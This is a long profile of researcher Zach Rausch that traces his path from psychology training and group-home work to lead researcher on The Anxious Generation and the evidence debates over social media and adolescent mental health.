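# Zach Rausch: his career from psychology training to The Anxious Generation and work on AI and children

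## Who is Zach Rausch, and what did he do before working with Jonathan Haidt?

Zach Rausch is a research scientist at New York University's Stern School of Business who studies how digital technology affects children and adolescents. He was lead researcher on *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the bestseller in which the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones, social media and the loss of free play caused a rise in mental illness among young people. Reletter's directory entry for Haidt's newsletter, *After Babel*, lists Rausch as the newsletter's editor and as managing director of Haidt's research group, the Tech and Society Lab.

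People concerned with AI and children read Rausch because the team began applying its argument about phones to AI chatbots in 2025. He also has an audience that most researchers lack. Haidt's newsletter, *After Babel*, lists more than 161,000 subscribers on its front page. Rausch has also testified on social media and adolescent mental health before several state legislatures, according to Child Mind Institute's *Zach Rausch, MS*.

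Haidt received his doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 1992 and taught psychology at the University of Virginia for 16 years. His earlier research was on moral intuitions and how they differ between cultures and political camps. He writes in his *Biography* that he set out to write about social media and democracy, with a single chapter on children, but the chapter grew into a book.

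### The book's argument

When *The Anxious Generation* was new, Rausch summarized its argument in a Washington Examiner interview, *Anxious Generation researcher says smartphones and helicopter parents are worsening youth mental health*: "we've been overprotecting kids in the real world, but underprotecting them online." On this account, the overprotection began in the 1980s, as parents shielded children from risk and so from practice in handling trouble by themselves. The underprotection came in the 2010s, when children's social lives moved onto smartphones and a phone-based childhood replaced a play-based one. Displacement links the two problems. Rausch told the newspaper that social media is a problem partly because of what it pushes out, and in slides for a Kentucky legislative committee, *Freeing The Anxious Generation*, he listed sleep, time outdoors, time with friends, reading and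 going on dates among the things at stake. If he is right, an app could harm children by taking up their time, even if nothing on the screen is harmful.

The Examiner also reported some of the book's figures. Since 2010, self-reported depression had risen by 145 percent among American girls aged 12 to 17, to nearly 30 percent, and by 161 percent among boys, to more than 10 percent. These figures imply starting points of roughly one girl in eight and one boy in twenty-five, so the boys' rise was steeper as a percentage but much smaller in absolute terms. Emergency-room visits for nonfatal self-injury rose by 188 percent among girls aged 10 to 14. This is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how willing teenagers are to describe themselves as depressed.

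Anxiety rose by 139 percent among people aged 18 to 25, by 103 percent among those aged 26 to 34, and by 52 percent among those aged 35 to 49. The larger increases among younger people fit a generational explanation, but imperfectly. People in the 26 to 34 group, whose rate doubled, would have been about 14 to 22 in 2010, so most of them had finished childhood before smartphones arrived. These figures also don't establish what caused the increases.

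### Education, and a study of what students value

According to his Child Mind Institute biography, Rausch has a BA in sociology and religious studies and an MS in psychological science, both from the State University of New York at New Paltz. He told the Examiner that his own struggles with mental health as an adolescent got him interested in psychology. He also studied Buddhism in Bodh Gaya, the town in eastern India where, by tradition, the Buddha reached enlightenment. His published biographies don't give dates for his degrees or his stay in Bodh Gaya.

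Rausch wrote *The Value Gap* with Glenn Geher, a professor of psychology at New Paltz, and Clare Redden. They tested whether current American undergraduates put emotional well-being and social justice ahead of academic freedom and the pursuit of truth, as Haidt and the lawyer Greg Lukianoff had portrayed them in *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018). The study had appeared by May 2023, when a blogger reposted its abstract, and by then Rausch was already working for Haidt.

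The three researchers asked how 574 American university students prioritised academic freedom, advancing knowledge, academic rigor, social justice and emotional well-being. They then looked at how well gender, generation, personality, major and political conservatism predicted how much weight students gave to each.

The study partly supported the book's portrait. Students from Gen Z, which the study defines as people born from 1995 to 2013, put more emphasis on emotional well-being and less on rigor than older students did. But politics was the strongest predictor of how much students valued social justice, with liberal students scoring higher, and gender mattered for four of the five values. Men scored higher than women on academic freedom and advancing knowledge, and lower on social justice and emotional well-being. Emotionally stable students tended to put more emphasis on advancing knowledge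 and less on well-being, while agreeable students, who tend to be warm and cooperative, did the reverse. Rausch and his co-authors concluded that gender is a crucial and underestimated part of the explanation.

This qualifies Haidt and Lukianoff's picture, since a campus can change because of who attends it, even if no generation has changed its mind. But women have been the majority of American undergraduates since about 1980, and Haidt dates the change he noticed on campus to 2014, so the mix of men and women can't easily explain the timing. The generational result is also hard to interpret, because in a sample made up entirely of students, those from earlier generations are also older. Someone who returns to university at 35 may prize rigor for reasons unrelated to their birth year.

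### Group homes and wilderness therapy

Before he worked on survey data about troubled adolescents, Rausch was a direct care worker in two psychiatric group homes, which are shared residences for people with mental illness. Direct care workers help residents with meals and daily routines and keep them company, while clinicians handle diagnosis and treatment.

He has talked more about his other job of this kind, in wilderness therapy. Counseling Today, a magazine for professional counselors, describes the method as intensive therapy in a natural setting with a counselor and a group of peers. It gives the example of David, a depressed young man who had made little progress with four mental health professionals before he spent 12 weeks in the high desert of southern Utah. He resisted at first, and the magazine credits the setting and the other participants with helping him socialize again. Rausch's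 trips were much shorter. As a counselor in a youth program of Connecticut's Department of Children and Families, the state's child welfare agency, he took campers out for one to three weeks at a time and was responsible for their welfare and education.

He told the Examiner that the job changed his life because, for the first time, people had trusted him with the care of a large number of children. "I think it impacted me more than probably all of the campers," he said.

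In the interview, Rausch called this kind of responsibility an essential part of becoming an adult, a view that fits the book's later argument. The Anxious Generation argues that children mature when adults give them increasing responsibility, and Haidt proposes bringing back rites of passage as a "ladder from childhood to adulthood", with known steps. Overprotective parents remove the early steps. Smartphones then act as what the book calls "experience blockers", because they hold the attention that a child would otherwise spend learning to deal with people and things off the screen.

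The story is weak evidence, and Rausch seems to have offered it as biography rather than proof. It concerns one person, and the counselor says he was the one who changed, whereas the book's claim is about children. It also bears only on the overprotection half of the thesis, since being trusted with a camping trip can help a young man grow up whether or not phones harm anyone. The story does help explain why Rausch, whose name comes up mostly in arguments about social media, keeps returning to play and independence. He told the newspaper that children need "lots and lots of experience and lots and lots of play", which he described as the way all mammals learn to govern themselves.

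Haidt and Rausch want schools to lock phones away for the whole day, since a ban that covers only lessons lets students use their phones between classes. They also want more recess and more after-school time in which children direct their own play and the supervising adult acts like a lifeguard instead of a referee. In the interview, the Examiner asked how schools could afford this when federal funding puts them under pressure to do well on standardized tests. Rausch acknowledged the difficulty and said the financial incentives do squeeze out play and recess.

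Parents face a different obstacle, which the book treats as a collective action problem: each family does what is best for its own child, and all of them end up worse off. A twelve-year-old without a phone is left out when every classmate has one, so parents give in one after another. Parents who would like to let a child roam face the same problem, because they fear the neighbours will think them neglectful. Rausch was optimistic because each family that holds out makes it a little easier for the next. He said the main obstacle was resignation, more than disagreement. He was presumably talking about parents, because academic critics did disagree, and Haidt had been answering them in the newsletter since 2023.

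### Heterodox Academy and the Center for Humane Technology

Rausch's first job connected to Haidt was at Heterodox Academy, where he was communications manager for two years, according to a biography on the podcast platform Podbean. Haidt co-founded the organization in September 2015 as a project of university faculty who wanted more diversity of viewpoint among professors, especially political diversity. Its mission, Haidt wrote in *Welcome to the After Babel Substack* (2023), is to improve research and teaching through open inquiry and constructive disagreement.

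Rausch hosted *Heterodox Out Loud*, the organisation's podcast, which turned posts from its blog into audio and added interviews with their authors. Play Podcasts' episode list credits him as host of more than thirty episodes, from 25 March 2021 until at least 16 June 2022. An April 2021 episode featured Geher, the New Paltz professor, on what happened when he invited the anthropologist Lionel Tiger to speak on campus. In July, Rausch presented a reading of one of Haidt's essays. Haidt chaired the organisation's board throughout this period.

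The programme leaned towards complaints about the academic left, as one might expect given the organisation's mission. Guests criticised diversity statements and the antiracism of the writer Ibram X. Kendi. But Rausch also interviewed Donald Moynihan, whose friend and co-author had been falsely accused of hostility to conservatives, and Ian Storey, who thinks that critics of intersectionality often miss its point. Rausch spent a year or more interviewing people who disagreed with one another, which was decent practice for his next job, where he would collect studies for and against his own employer's thesis. The interviews were not research, though, and they were mostly about speech and politics in universities, with very little about teenagers and their phones.

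Rausch also worked as a researcher at the Center for Humane Technology, a job closer to what he does now. The Center is an American nonprofit, co-founded by the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris, that campaigns against products built to capture and hold people's attention. It has since taken up AI as well. Later biographies list the Center among Rausch's previous jobs, but the Podbean biography, written when *The Anxious Generation* was new, describes him as Haidt's lead researcher and a researcher for the Center at the same time. In *Social Media*, a page of resources on his website, Haidt credits a list of proposed social media reforms to work with Rausch and the Center's Camille Carlton.

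## What did he do as lead researcher on The Anxious Generation?

Haidt hired Rausch in early 2020, as the pandemic arrived, to help him keep track of research. Rausch was finishing his master's degree at New Paltz, and Haidt had read his blog post about *The Coddling of the American Mind*. Haidt describes the hiring in his introduction to his and Rausch's *The Teen Mental Health Crisis is International, Part 1* (2023). The writer Cal Newport says in *What's Worrying Jonathan Haidt Now?* that Rausch was on the team in 2019, probably because Rausch's name now appears on documents that Haidt began that year with the psychologist Jean Twenge. By Haidt's account, Rausch was already working as his research assistant when Rausch began hosting Heterodox Academy's podcast in 2021.

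### How one book became two

At that point Haidt had no plan for a book about children. He had set aside a sabbatical in 2021 to write about capitalism, but he kept outlining articles on why everything seemed to be going haywire. He pitched eight of them to The Atlantic, whose editor-in-chief told him to write one big essay instead. After it appeared in April 2022, Haidt sold Penguin Press a book on the same subject, *After Babel: Adapting to a World We Can No Longer Share*. When the chapter on children grew too big for that book, he split the project in two and decided to write the book about children first, with the working title *Kids in Space*. Haidt writes in *About the After Babel Substack* that in early 2023 he expected to write both books in two years. *The Anxious Generation* came out in March 2024, with the book on democracy still to come.

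Haidt launched the newsletter on 1 February 2023 so that critics could find his mistakes before the manuscripts went to the publisher. In an early version of his launch post, he describes Rausch only as "my research assistant for both books". In a later revision, he also calls Rausch "my lead researcher", says the newsletter is half of Rausch's job, and asks readers to help pay his salary by subscribing for $50 a year. Paying subscribers got no extra articles, and the leftover money went to four nonprofits Haidt had founded.

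Haidt originally planned to take no money. He had watched professors become more inflammatory because inflammatory posts brought in subscribers, a process known as audience capture. Paying an employee out of subscriptions restores some of that incentive, though it is presumably weak for a tenured professor who gives away the surplus.

### How a collaborative review works

Haidt hired Rausch to look after collaborative reviews. These are public Google documents that collect the studies on a disputed question and are open to corrections from other researchers. Haidt and Twenge posted the first two in 2019, and Rausch later joined them as a curator.

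One of the two, on adolescent mood disorders, concerns whether young people's mental health really got worse. It starts with surveys in which teenagers describe themselves, then covers hospital admissions for self-harm, and then suicides. Haidt uses that order in *The Teen Mental Illness Epidemic Began Around 2012* to answer skeptics who thought teenagers had only become more willing to report their troubles.

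The other document, Haidt, Rausch and Twenge's *Social Media and Mental Health*, takes up whether social media is a cause. A Google Scholar search in 2019 returned 72,000 results, so the curators started with papers from 2014 onward that either side was citing. They sort the papers by method:

- Correlational studies compare heavy and light users at one moment.
- Longitudinal studies test whether use now predicts trouble later.
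- Experiments change people's use and measure what happens.

Each method has one list of studies that found harm and another of studies that found none. Each entry reprints the paper's abstract. Researchers can ask for permission to comment, and the curators reply underneath.

The first entry, for example, is a study of 120,115 English adolescents by Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein. It found that moderate screen users had slightly better well-being than non-users, while heavier users had worse. Haidt commented that the drop was sharpest for smartphones. Przybylski replied that heavy use explained 1 percent or less of the variation in well-being, and that the link was about a third as strong as the one between well-being and eating breakfast regularly. Twenge answered that in the same data, low well-being was twice as common among heavy smartphone users as among light ones.

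Przybylski and Twenge can both be right. Suppose there are equal numbers of light and heavy phone users, and 5 percent of the light users and 10 percent of the heavy users have low well-being. Heavy users have twice the rate, yet phone use explains only about 1 percent of the variation, because most people in both groups are fine. They disagree mainly about which number a parent should care about, and neither number shows that phone use caused the low well-being.

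Haidt and colleagues admit several of the method's weaknesses. They haven't searched the literature exhaustively. Haidt and Twenge had both argued in books that social media was harmful before they started collecting studies, and they warn readers about their own confirmation bias. The list of experiments that found harm is about 34 pages long and the list of those that found none is about seven, but the curators tell readers not to judge the evidence by the lengths of the lists, since journals are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect.

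Some of the later reviews also served as notes for the book. Haidt and Rausch (2022) wrote in the introduction to *Digital Media Effects on Adolescents* that "the great rewiring changed everything" and noted which material would go in which chapter. In the December 2023 version, from three months before the book was published, the "Cautions and caveats" section contains only the words "To come".

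### The international comparison

In 2021 Haidt asked Rausch to find out how many countries had the same problem. Rausch thought Haidt was crazy to ask, but he collected every relevant study he could find. Knowing how many countries were affected narrows the list of possible causes. School shootings, which many Americans blamed, can hardly explain why girls in New Zealand became more anxious.

He reported the first results in two posts in the newsletter After Babel in spring 2023. Its archive lists Rausch and Haidt as authors, in that order. Haidt wrote a short introduction to each post, and the rest is in Rausch's voice.

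The post of 29 March covers the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. For each country, Rausch looked for one measure of mood, usually from a survey, and one of self-harm or psychiatric hospitalization. In the American data, both measures worsened from the early 2010s, and rates rose more in percentage points for girls than for boys and for Gen Z than for older people. He checked the other countries for the same pattern and concluded that all five fit, although he had no trend for anxiety and depression in Canada and no comparison of generations in the United Kingdom.

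On 19 April he covered the Nordic countries, which were a better test. They have strong safety nets and high social trust, and their children get more unsupervised play, so Rausch expected them to look different. He worked with Thomas Potrebny, a Norwegian health researcher, on a World Health Organization survey of 11- to 15-year-olds. They counted children as highly distressed if they had at least three of four problems (feeling low, nervousness, irritability and trouble sleeping) every week or more often. The share of girls who met that standard barely changed before 2010, then rose by more than eight percentage points by 2018.

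| Group | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian women, 15–30 | Rate own mental health very good or excellent | 76.5% (2009) | 54% (2019) |
| Ontario girls, 13–17 | Emergency visits for self-harm, per 100,000 | 294 (2010) | 702 (2017) |
| British girls, 13–16 | Self-harm in primary care records, per 100,000 | 689 (2011) | 1,235 (2013) |
| Australian women, 16–24 | High or very high distress | 14.2% (2013) | 35.1% (2020) |
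| New Zealand women, 15–24 | A doctor has diagnosed anxiety | about 3% (2007) | 24.8% (2020) |
| Nordic girls, 11–15 | High distress | 11.0% (2010) | 19.4% (2018) |

The rows measure different things, so they can't show which country is worst off. The New Zealand figure is probably the weakest. Rausch himself suspected that it partly reflects greater awareness of anxiety and changes in how doctors diagnose it. The Australian and New Zealand figures also end in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. In Finland, generalized anxiety among girls rose from 15.5 to 19.7 percent between 2013 and 2019, then jumped to 30.2 percent by 2021, which suggests how much including pandemic years can affect the results. The pooled Nordic figure is more convincing because it stops in 2018 and children in all five countries answered the same questions.

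Rausch also made some errors. He first labeled the British figures as hospitalizations, and corrected this after a reader, Louis Appleby, pointed it out. Two others remain. The first post calls a rise from 5 to 15 percent a 300 percent increase, when it is 200 percent. The second post gives the rise in depression among Norwegian women in their twenties, from 19.1 to 32.0 percent, as 132.6 percent, when it is about 68 percent. Neither changes the overall picture, but his percentages are worth checking against the underlying rates before quoting them.

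Self-harm is a bigger problem for the pattern. In Sweden, hospital treatment for it didn't jump until 2020. In Denmark, it peaked in 2007 and then fell until at least 2016, even as young Danes reported worsening mental health. Haidt and Rausch included these results, and Rausch asked about the Danish decline on a trip to Denmark in November 2023. A Danish researcher told him that the most likely explanation was restrictions on over-the-counter painkillers, which many young people use to poison themselves. Denmark set a minimum age of 18 for buying them in 2011 and limited pack sizes in 2013. The restrictions came too late to explain the first years of the decline, though Denmark also expanded its suicide prevention clinics in 2007. If that explanation is right, it makes the rest of the evidence a little harder to interpret, because hospital figures can change for reasons unrelated to how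 unhappy teenagers are.

Rausch made a stronger claim about causes in the first post than in the second. In March he wrote that he and Haidt knew of only one theory that fit, the move to smartphones and a phone-based childhood, and he invited readers to suggest others. In April he wrote that causality was not his subject, though he thought the timing matched Haidt's account. In a footnote he mentioned another possible cause, since Nordic teenagers, especially girls, reported more academic pressure between 2012 and 2018. He said this might explain part of the rise there but didn't match American trends.

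Comparisons like these can rule out a cause that exists in only one country, but they can't separate the effect of smartphones from that of everything else that changed across rich countries at about the same time. They also don't show whether the children who got worse were the ones with phones. The findings fit poorly with the other half of the book's thesis, too. If freedom to play protects children, Nordic teenagers should have fared better than Americans, yet Rausch found that their self-reported problems grew about as much. He also asked about this in Denmark, where people told him that fewer children were cycling on city streets, but he couldn't find clear data on play.

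The series then covered suicide rates in the English-speaking countries, followed by Europe. In the post on Europe, *The Youth Mental Health Crisis is International Part 4*, Rausch reports that girls in wealthy, secular and individualistic countries fared worst. This implies that the society around a girl affects how badly she does, so phones alone are an incomplete explanation.

### His part in the book

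Rausch was the lead researcher on *The Anxious Generation* (2024), and Haidt is its only author. The copyright page lists Haidt alone, but *Zach Rausch*, a guest page on the website of the Californian radio station KCRW, calls Rausch a co-author, and the Washington Examiner wrote that he "helped" Haidt write the book.

Haidt's *Acknowledgements* (2024) credit Rausch with leading the work on two questions: what was happening in other countries, and what was happening to boys, who were getting worse although they used social media less than girls. By the time Haidt started writing in fall 2022, Rausch had become his "thought partner and editor", and they worked together intensively for fourteen months. Haidt says he couldn't have written the book without him. Lenore Skenazy, the president of the childhood-independence group Let Grow, has a stronger claim than Rausch to have co-written parts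 of the book, because Haidt invited her to write chapters 10, 11 and 12 with him, on what governments, schools and parents can do.

Rausch shares the byline with Haidt on the book's online material, *Supplements for Each Chapter* (Haidt and Rausch, 2024), where they published graphs and text they had cut from the printed version. The supplement to chapter 7 links to a spreadsheet with every data point behind the chapter's graphs, and they invite skeptics to use it to replicate their work.

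### Kentucky, and the new lab

After the book came out, Rausch presented its argument to legislators. His undated slides for Kentucky's Interim Joint Committee on Education give his title as associate research scientist and list Haidt as support. Alongside national trends, he cited one figure for Kentucky, a 78.4 percent rise since 2010 in the suicide rate among people aged 10 to 24. He also described a study in which students wanted about $50 to give up Instagram or TikTok for four weeks, but would have paid to do it if most other students quit too. He used this to argue for collective action, and asked the state to encourage phone-free schools, pay for phone lockers and pouches, and fund research.

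The slides are much more one-sided than the collaborative reviews. One has the heading "Evidence of Harm Is Everywhere", and none lists the studies that found no harm. His graph captions also give mostly relative increases, although he had written in 2023 that absolute increases matter more for public health. Advocates usually present evidence this way, and Rausch may have added qualifications aloud. But legislators who saw only the slides would not have learned that researchers disagree.

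Rausch was still an associate research scientist in January 2025, when the Child Mind Institute advertised an online talk by him. *Social Media Companies Harm Young People*, by Haidt and Rausch, describes him in an author note as a senior research scientist and Haidt's chief researcher. In 2025 the team formally established the Tech and Society Lab at NYU Stern, with Rausch as managing director and chief researcher. Its staff page lists several research associates, so he now directs the kind of work that Haidt once hired him to do. In 2026 he and Haidt co-wrote a chapter of the World Happiness Report.

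*A Year of Real Progress for Kids* (Haidt, Rausch and Arnold, 2025) describes three connected organizations. The lab does research, the After Babel newsletter publishes essays, and the Anxious Generation Movement campaigns for policy and cultural change. Alexa Arnold joined after the book's release to build the campaigning side. The newsletter published 67 articles by 66 authors in 2025, so much of its content is other people's work.

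Subscriptions used to help pay Rausch. The three write that the whole operation is now "completely powered by philanthropy". Donations should reduce audience capture, but they bring a different pressure, because the team asks for them through the campaign's website, from people who want phones out of schools and children off social media. Rausch runs the lab that would have to report a finding that social media is mostly harmless, and such a finding would hurt the campaign.

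## How has he defended the claim that social media harms adolescents?

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed *The Anxious Generation* for the journal Nature in March 2024. Haidt and Rausch call her their most vocal critic. Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* quotes her as writing that science doesn't support the book's suggestion that digital technology is causing an epidemic of mental illness, and that blaming social media could distract people from the real causes. She accepts that depressed teenagers tend to use social media more, but she thinks their problems usually come first. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* quotes her as saying that young people who already have problems use the platforms more, or use them differently.

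Other critics think the link is too small to matter. Przybylski, who works at Oxford, had already argued this in the team's collaborative review. He co-wrote a 2019 study of more than 350,000 American and British adolescents in which digital technology use explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026). Przybylski says Haidt lacks the extraordinary evidence his claims require.

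Rausch answered the critics in a July 2024 interview with Fortune, *Is teen social media use a crisis or moral panic?* (Greenfield, 2024). He called the dispute "a normal academic debate" and said he was open to the idea that "maybe we're somewhat wrong" about how much of the past decade's change smartphones and social media explain. But he still thought the team was on very strong footing in saying that these technologies had caused a substantial increase in anxiety, depression and self-harm.

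He also told Greenfield that social media could be unsafe even without a mental health crisis, since regulators take children's products off the market when they kill 50 children a year. He said the decisive experiment on causation would assign two groups of children to different kinds of childhood, which no one could ethically do, so he tries to compensate by combining many kinds of evidence. When he has doubts, he said, he talks to a teenager, a parent or a teacher. Those conversations are a poor check on the theory, because someone can be right that a child is struggling but wrong about why.

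### The exchange with Vuorre and Przybylski

In 2025 Rausch joined a more technical argument, over three studies by Przybylski and Matti Vuorre, a psychologist at Tilburg University:

- The first (2023) compared Facebook adoption with well-being in 72 countries. Facebook supplied the user numbers, and the well-being data came from the Gallup World Poll.
- The second (2023) compared internet users and mobile-broadband subscriptions per head with well-being in 168 countries. It also used estimates of mental illness in 202 countries from the Global Burden of Disease project.
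- The third (2024) compared the well-being of people with and without internet access, using eight measures and many combinations of statistical choices.

Three studies by Vuorre and Przybylski found no consistent link between the technology they examined and worse well-being, and people often cite them as evidence that social media doesn't harm adolescents. Sigaud, Rausch, McClean and Haidt disputed this in a 2025 preprint, *How Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski May Have Obscured the Impact*.

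Their main objection was to "blending", or averaging across groups and technologies that may have different effects. Facebook's younger age group, for instance, ran from 13 to 34. Suppose teenage girls make up a tenth of such a group, and social media lowers their well-being by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much scores vary) without affecting anyone else. The group's average would fall by only a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which researchers could easily miss.

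The four also objected that Facebook had chosen both the countries and the age groups. They said that Gallup had only about 40 respondents for each combination of country, year, sex and age group, and that the Global Burden of Disease figures depend heavily on statistical modeling. Rausch had earlier found that those figures differed greatly from better data from four countries. Finally, the studies were correlational, and two of them did not adjust for factors such as national income or unemployment.

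Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) answered each point in *Where Science Meets Discourse*. They had estimated results separately for each country and, in the 2024 study, for each year. They had disclosed Facebook's role and the weaknesses of the disease estimates in the original papers, and had found the same basic pattern in data that didn't come from the industry. (Vuorre discloses unpaid consultations for Meta, Facebook's parent company.) They had stated in all three papers that they couldn't establish causation, and they had never set out to study teenage girls' use of social media.

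Vuorre and Przybylski seem to be right about countries and years, but their last point concedes most of what matters to Rausch. If the studies weren't about girls on social media, nobody should use them to refute a claim about those girls. The commentary makes roughly this point in its published title, *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used* to assess the impact on adolescents. This title is mainly a warning to people who cite the studies, whereas the old one implied that Vuorre and Przybylski had hidden something.

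Przybylski and Vuorre also applied the team's complaint about missing variables to the team's own work. An unmeasured cause can create the appearance of harm as well as hide it, and Rausch's international comparisons don't adjust for national income or unemployment either.

### Seven lines of evidence

Haidt and Rausch (2026) make the team's fullest case in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report. They set it out like a trial, say they are "making the case for the prosecution", and recommend Odgers's review to their readers. They ask for the standard of proof used in civil cases, where a jury decides which side is probably right. They reason that wrongly restricting social media would mostly make children wait until 16 for an account, while wrongly calling it safe would harm millions.

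| Line of evidence | An example |
|---|---|
| What young people say | 47% of Americans aged 18–27 wish TikTok had never existed |
| What parents, teachers and clinicians say | 62% of American parents wish the same |
| Company documents | Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports of sextortion a month in 2022 |
| Cross-sectional studies | British 14-year-olds who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who used it for less than one |
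| Longitudinal studies | Among 6,595 Americans aged 12–15, heavy use predicted more symptoms such as anxiety and depression later |
| Experiments in cutting use | Across 32 trials, depression fell by 0.19 standard deviations on average |
| Natural experiments | Mental health worsened after high-speed internet arrived in parts of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States |

Haidt and Rausch describe the seven lines of evidence as independent, but internal research from Meta appears under four of them, as user surveys, a survey of clinicians, company documents and an experiment. The opinion surveys may also partly reflect the public debate. The Harris Poll surveyed parents for them in 2025, a year after *The Anxious Generation* came out and became a bestseller with its argument that social media was hurting children.

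Haidt and Rausch reply that people can judge for themselves whether social media harms them. They compare it to a food allergy, whose effects a person can notice within minutes and on many occasions, and contrast it with the causes of cancer, which act slowly. The comparison works well for a cruel message or a sleepless night, but less well for depression that develops over months, because a teenager can't know how she would have felt without the app.

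The longitudinal studies are the most direct test of Odgers's view that distress comes first, and their results are mixed. Haidt and Rausch say that none of the three studies she cited shows only that depression leads to social media use. One didn't measure time on social media, and another found effects in both directions among girls. But as the two were finishing the chapter, Cheng and colleagues published a study in which social media use didn't predict later symptoms in boys or girls. Haidt and Rausch report this result in an endnote and say they have asked for the data.

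Experiments provide stronger evidence of causation. Researchers randomly assign some people to cut back on social media, so the groups shouldn't differ beforehand. In one trial, 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 either limited themselves to an hour a day for three weeks or carried on as usual, and those who cut back became less depressed and anxious. However, participants know which group they are in and may report feeling better because they expect to. Many were also college students, so the results may not apply to 12-year-olds. Haidt and Rausch think the experiments understate the harm to younger adolescents, since puberty may be an especially sensitive period.

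The psychologist Christopher Ferguson reached a different conclusion from much the same literature. He pooled 27 experiments and found that cutting back on social media had an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. Because the interval included zero, he wrote that the results undermined the claim that cutting back would improve adolescents' mental health. The team's collaborator David Stein reports in Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* that Ferguson also announced that cutting back has "NO impact".

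Rausch and Haidt responded in a 2025 commentary that Ferguson had combined unlike studies, including some that didn't reduce social media use. When other researchers split his data by the length of the experiment, mental health got worse in experiments shorter than a week (−0.175) and better in longer ones (0.156). Withdrawal might explain this, since someone who has just quit may be irritable for a few days, but splitting data after seeing the results can also produce patterns by chance. Still, Ferguson's announcement overstated his findings. His interval includes 0.19, the benefit for depression that Haidt and Rausch cite, so his analysis can't rule out an effect of that size.

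The natural experiments compare places that got high-speed internet earlier with places that got it later. They cover whole populations, which the trials can't, but fast internet brings games, pornography and streaming along with social media. Haidt and Rausch found one study with the opposite result, in which well-being improved as broadband spread across the United States from 2000 to 2008. The researchers attributed the improvement to local economic growth.

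### From harm to users to a population-level effect

Haidt and Rausch separate two questions that people on both sides of the debate often treat as one. The "product safety question" is whether ordinary use of social media puts a young person at substantially higher risk of mental illness or regularly exposes them to serious harm. The "historical trends question" is whether social media was a major cause of the rise in adolescent mental illness in the 2010s. They regard the first question as settled and consider it highly plausible that the answer to the second is yes.

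They try to support the second answer from the first by estimating how many adolescents are harmed. They estimate that about 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 use social media. If 10 percent use it compulsively, that is nearly four million people. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, which they convert into 5.7 million American adolescents a week. This is a slip, since 13 percent of 39 million is about 5.1 million. The larger problem is that they apply a rate for young teenagers on Instagram to users aged 10 to 19 on every platform.

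Even a correct count of victims today wouldn't establish what happened in 2012 or show that the average got worse. A population-level effect is a net change, so it also depends on how many teenagers the platforms helped and how much online bullying replaced bullying that would have happened at school.

Their second calculation is better because it shows how a small average effect can matter. They take a well-being scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. About 7.7 percent of people score below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations (about a point and a half), the average benefit in the experiments, that share would fall by roughly a third, to about 5 percent.

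This assumes that the most depressed teenagers would benefit as much as everyone else, and that an effect measured over a few weeks would last. The result also depends on the size of the effect. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) cites a figure of 0.09 standard deviations from the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies well-being. With that figure, the fall would be about a sixth. The institute still thinks that an effect this small could do substantial harm across millions of users.

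Another part of the same report, CommBox's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), compares social media use with belonging at school. For girls in the UK and Ireland, the gain in life satisfaction associated with moving from a low to a high sense of belonging is four times the gain associated with moving from high to low social media use. Across 47 countries, the ratio is six. These are correlations too, and Haidt and Rausch would probably point out that heavy phone use may itself weaken belonging.

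### What the companies knew

The team began working through court documents in 2025. For *TikTok Is Harming Children at an Industrial Scale*, published that January, Haidt and Rausch collected statements by employees and executives from briefs by the attorneys general of Kentucky and Nebraska. One executive said the product has compulsive use "baked into it". In April they did the same for Snapchat in *Snapchat Is Harming Children at an Industrial Scale* (Haidt and Rausch, 2025). They write that they were prompted to look further by an internal email about sextortion, the practice of threatening to publish a victim's sexual images. According to the email, the 10,000 monthly reports were probably only a fraction of the abuse.

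In January 2026 they launched a collection of Meta's own research, announced in After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*. The Tech and Society Lab says it reviewed thousands of documents from whistleblowers and state lawsuits and found 31 internal studies. In the lab's view, these studies show that Meta knew its products were harming adolescents and concealed it.

Documents like these are good evidence of what people inside a company believed, what users had reported to them, and what they did next. They are much weaker evidence about causes. A Meta researcher who wrote to a colleague that Instagram "is a drug" was expressing an opinion, however well informed. Plaintiffs' lawyers also chose many of the quotations to win a case. In their headings, Haidt and Rausch write that each company "knows or believes" it is harming children, but by the end of each discussion they drop "or believes" and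 write that the employees know.

The internal studies also vary in strength. Amplifier's *Moral Panics Aplenty* criticizes some of Facebook's studies for using leading questions, such as whether people think Instagram affects their mental health. Project Mercury is harder to dismiss. In 2020 Meta and the measurement company Nielsen asked a randomly selected group of users to deactivate Facebook for a week, and according to Meta's own summary, they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. As in the other experiments, though, participants knew they had quit, and the study tested Facebook, which isn't where most teenagers spend their time.

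Meta called off further work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by the existing media narrative about the company, according to internal documents that Haidt and Rausch cite. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2024 that a National Academies of Sciences report didn't support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent mental health at the population level. Haidt and Rausch reply that he was addressing only the historical question, and that the same report has a long chapter on harms to individuals.

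Documents unsealed in October 2026 show that Meta had set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Haidt, as Law360 reported in *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Employees discussed a "whisper strategy" at meetings on 7 and 8 March 2023, about five weeks after he launched the newsletter, according to De Bruyckere's *Meta wilde wetenschappers tegen Jonathan Haidt opzetten* (2026). De Bruyckere, who blogs about education and has his own reservations about Haidt's claims, wrote that this reminded him of the tobacco industry.

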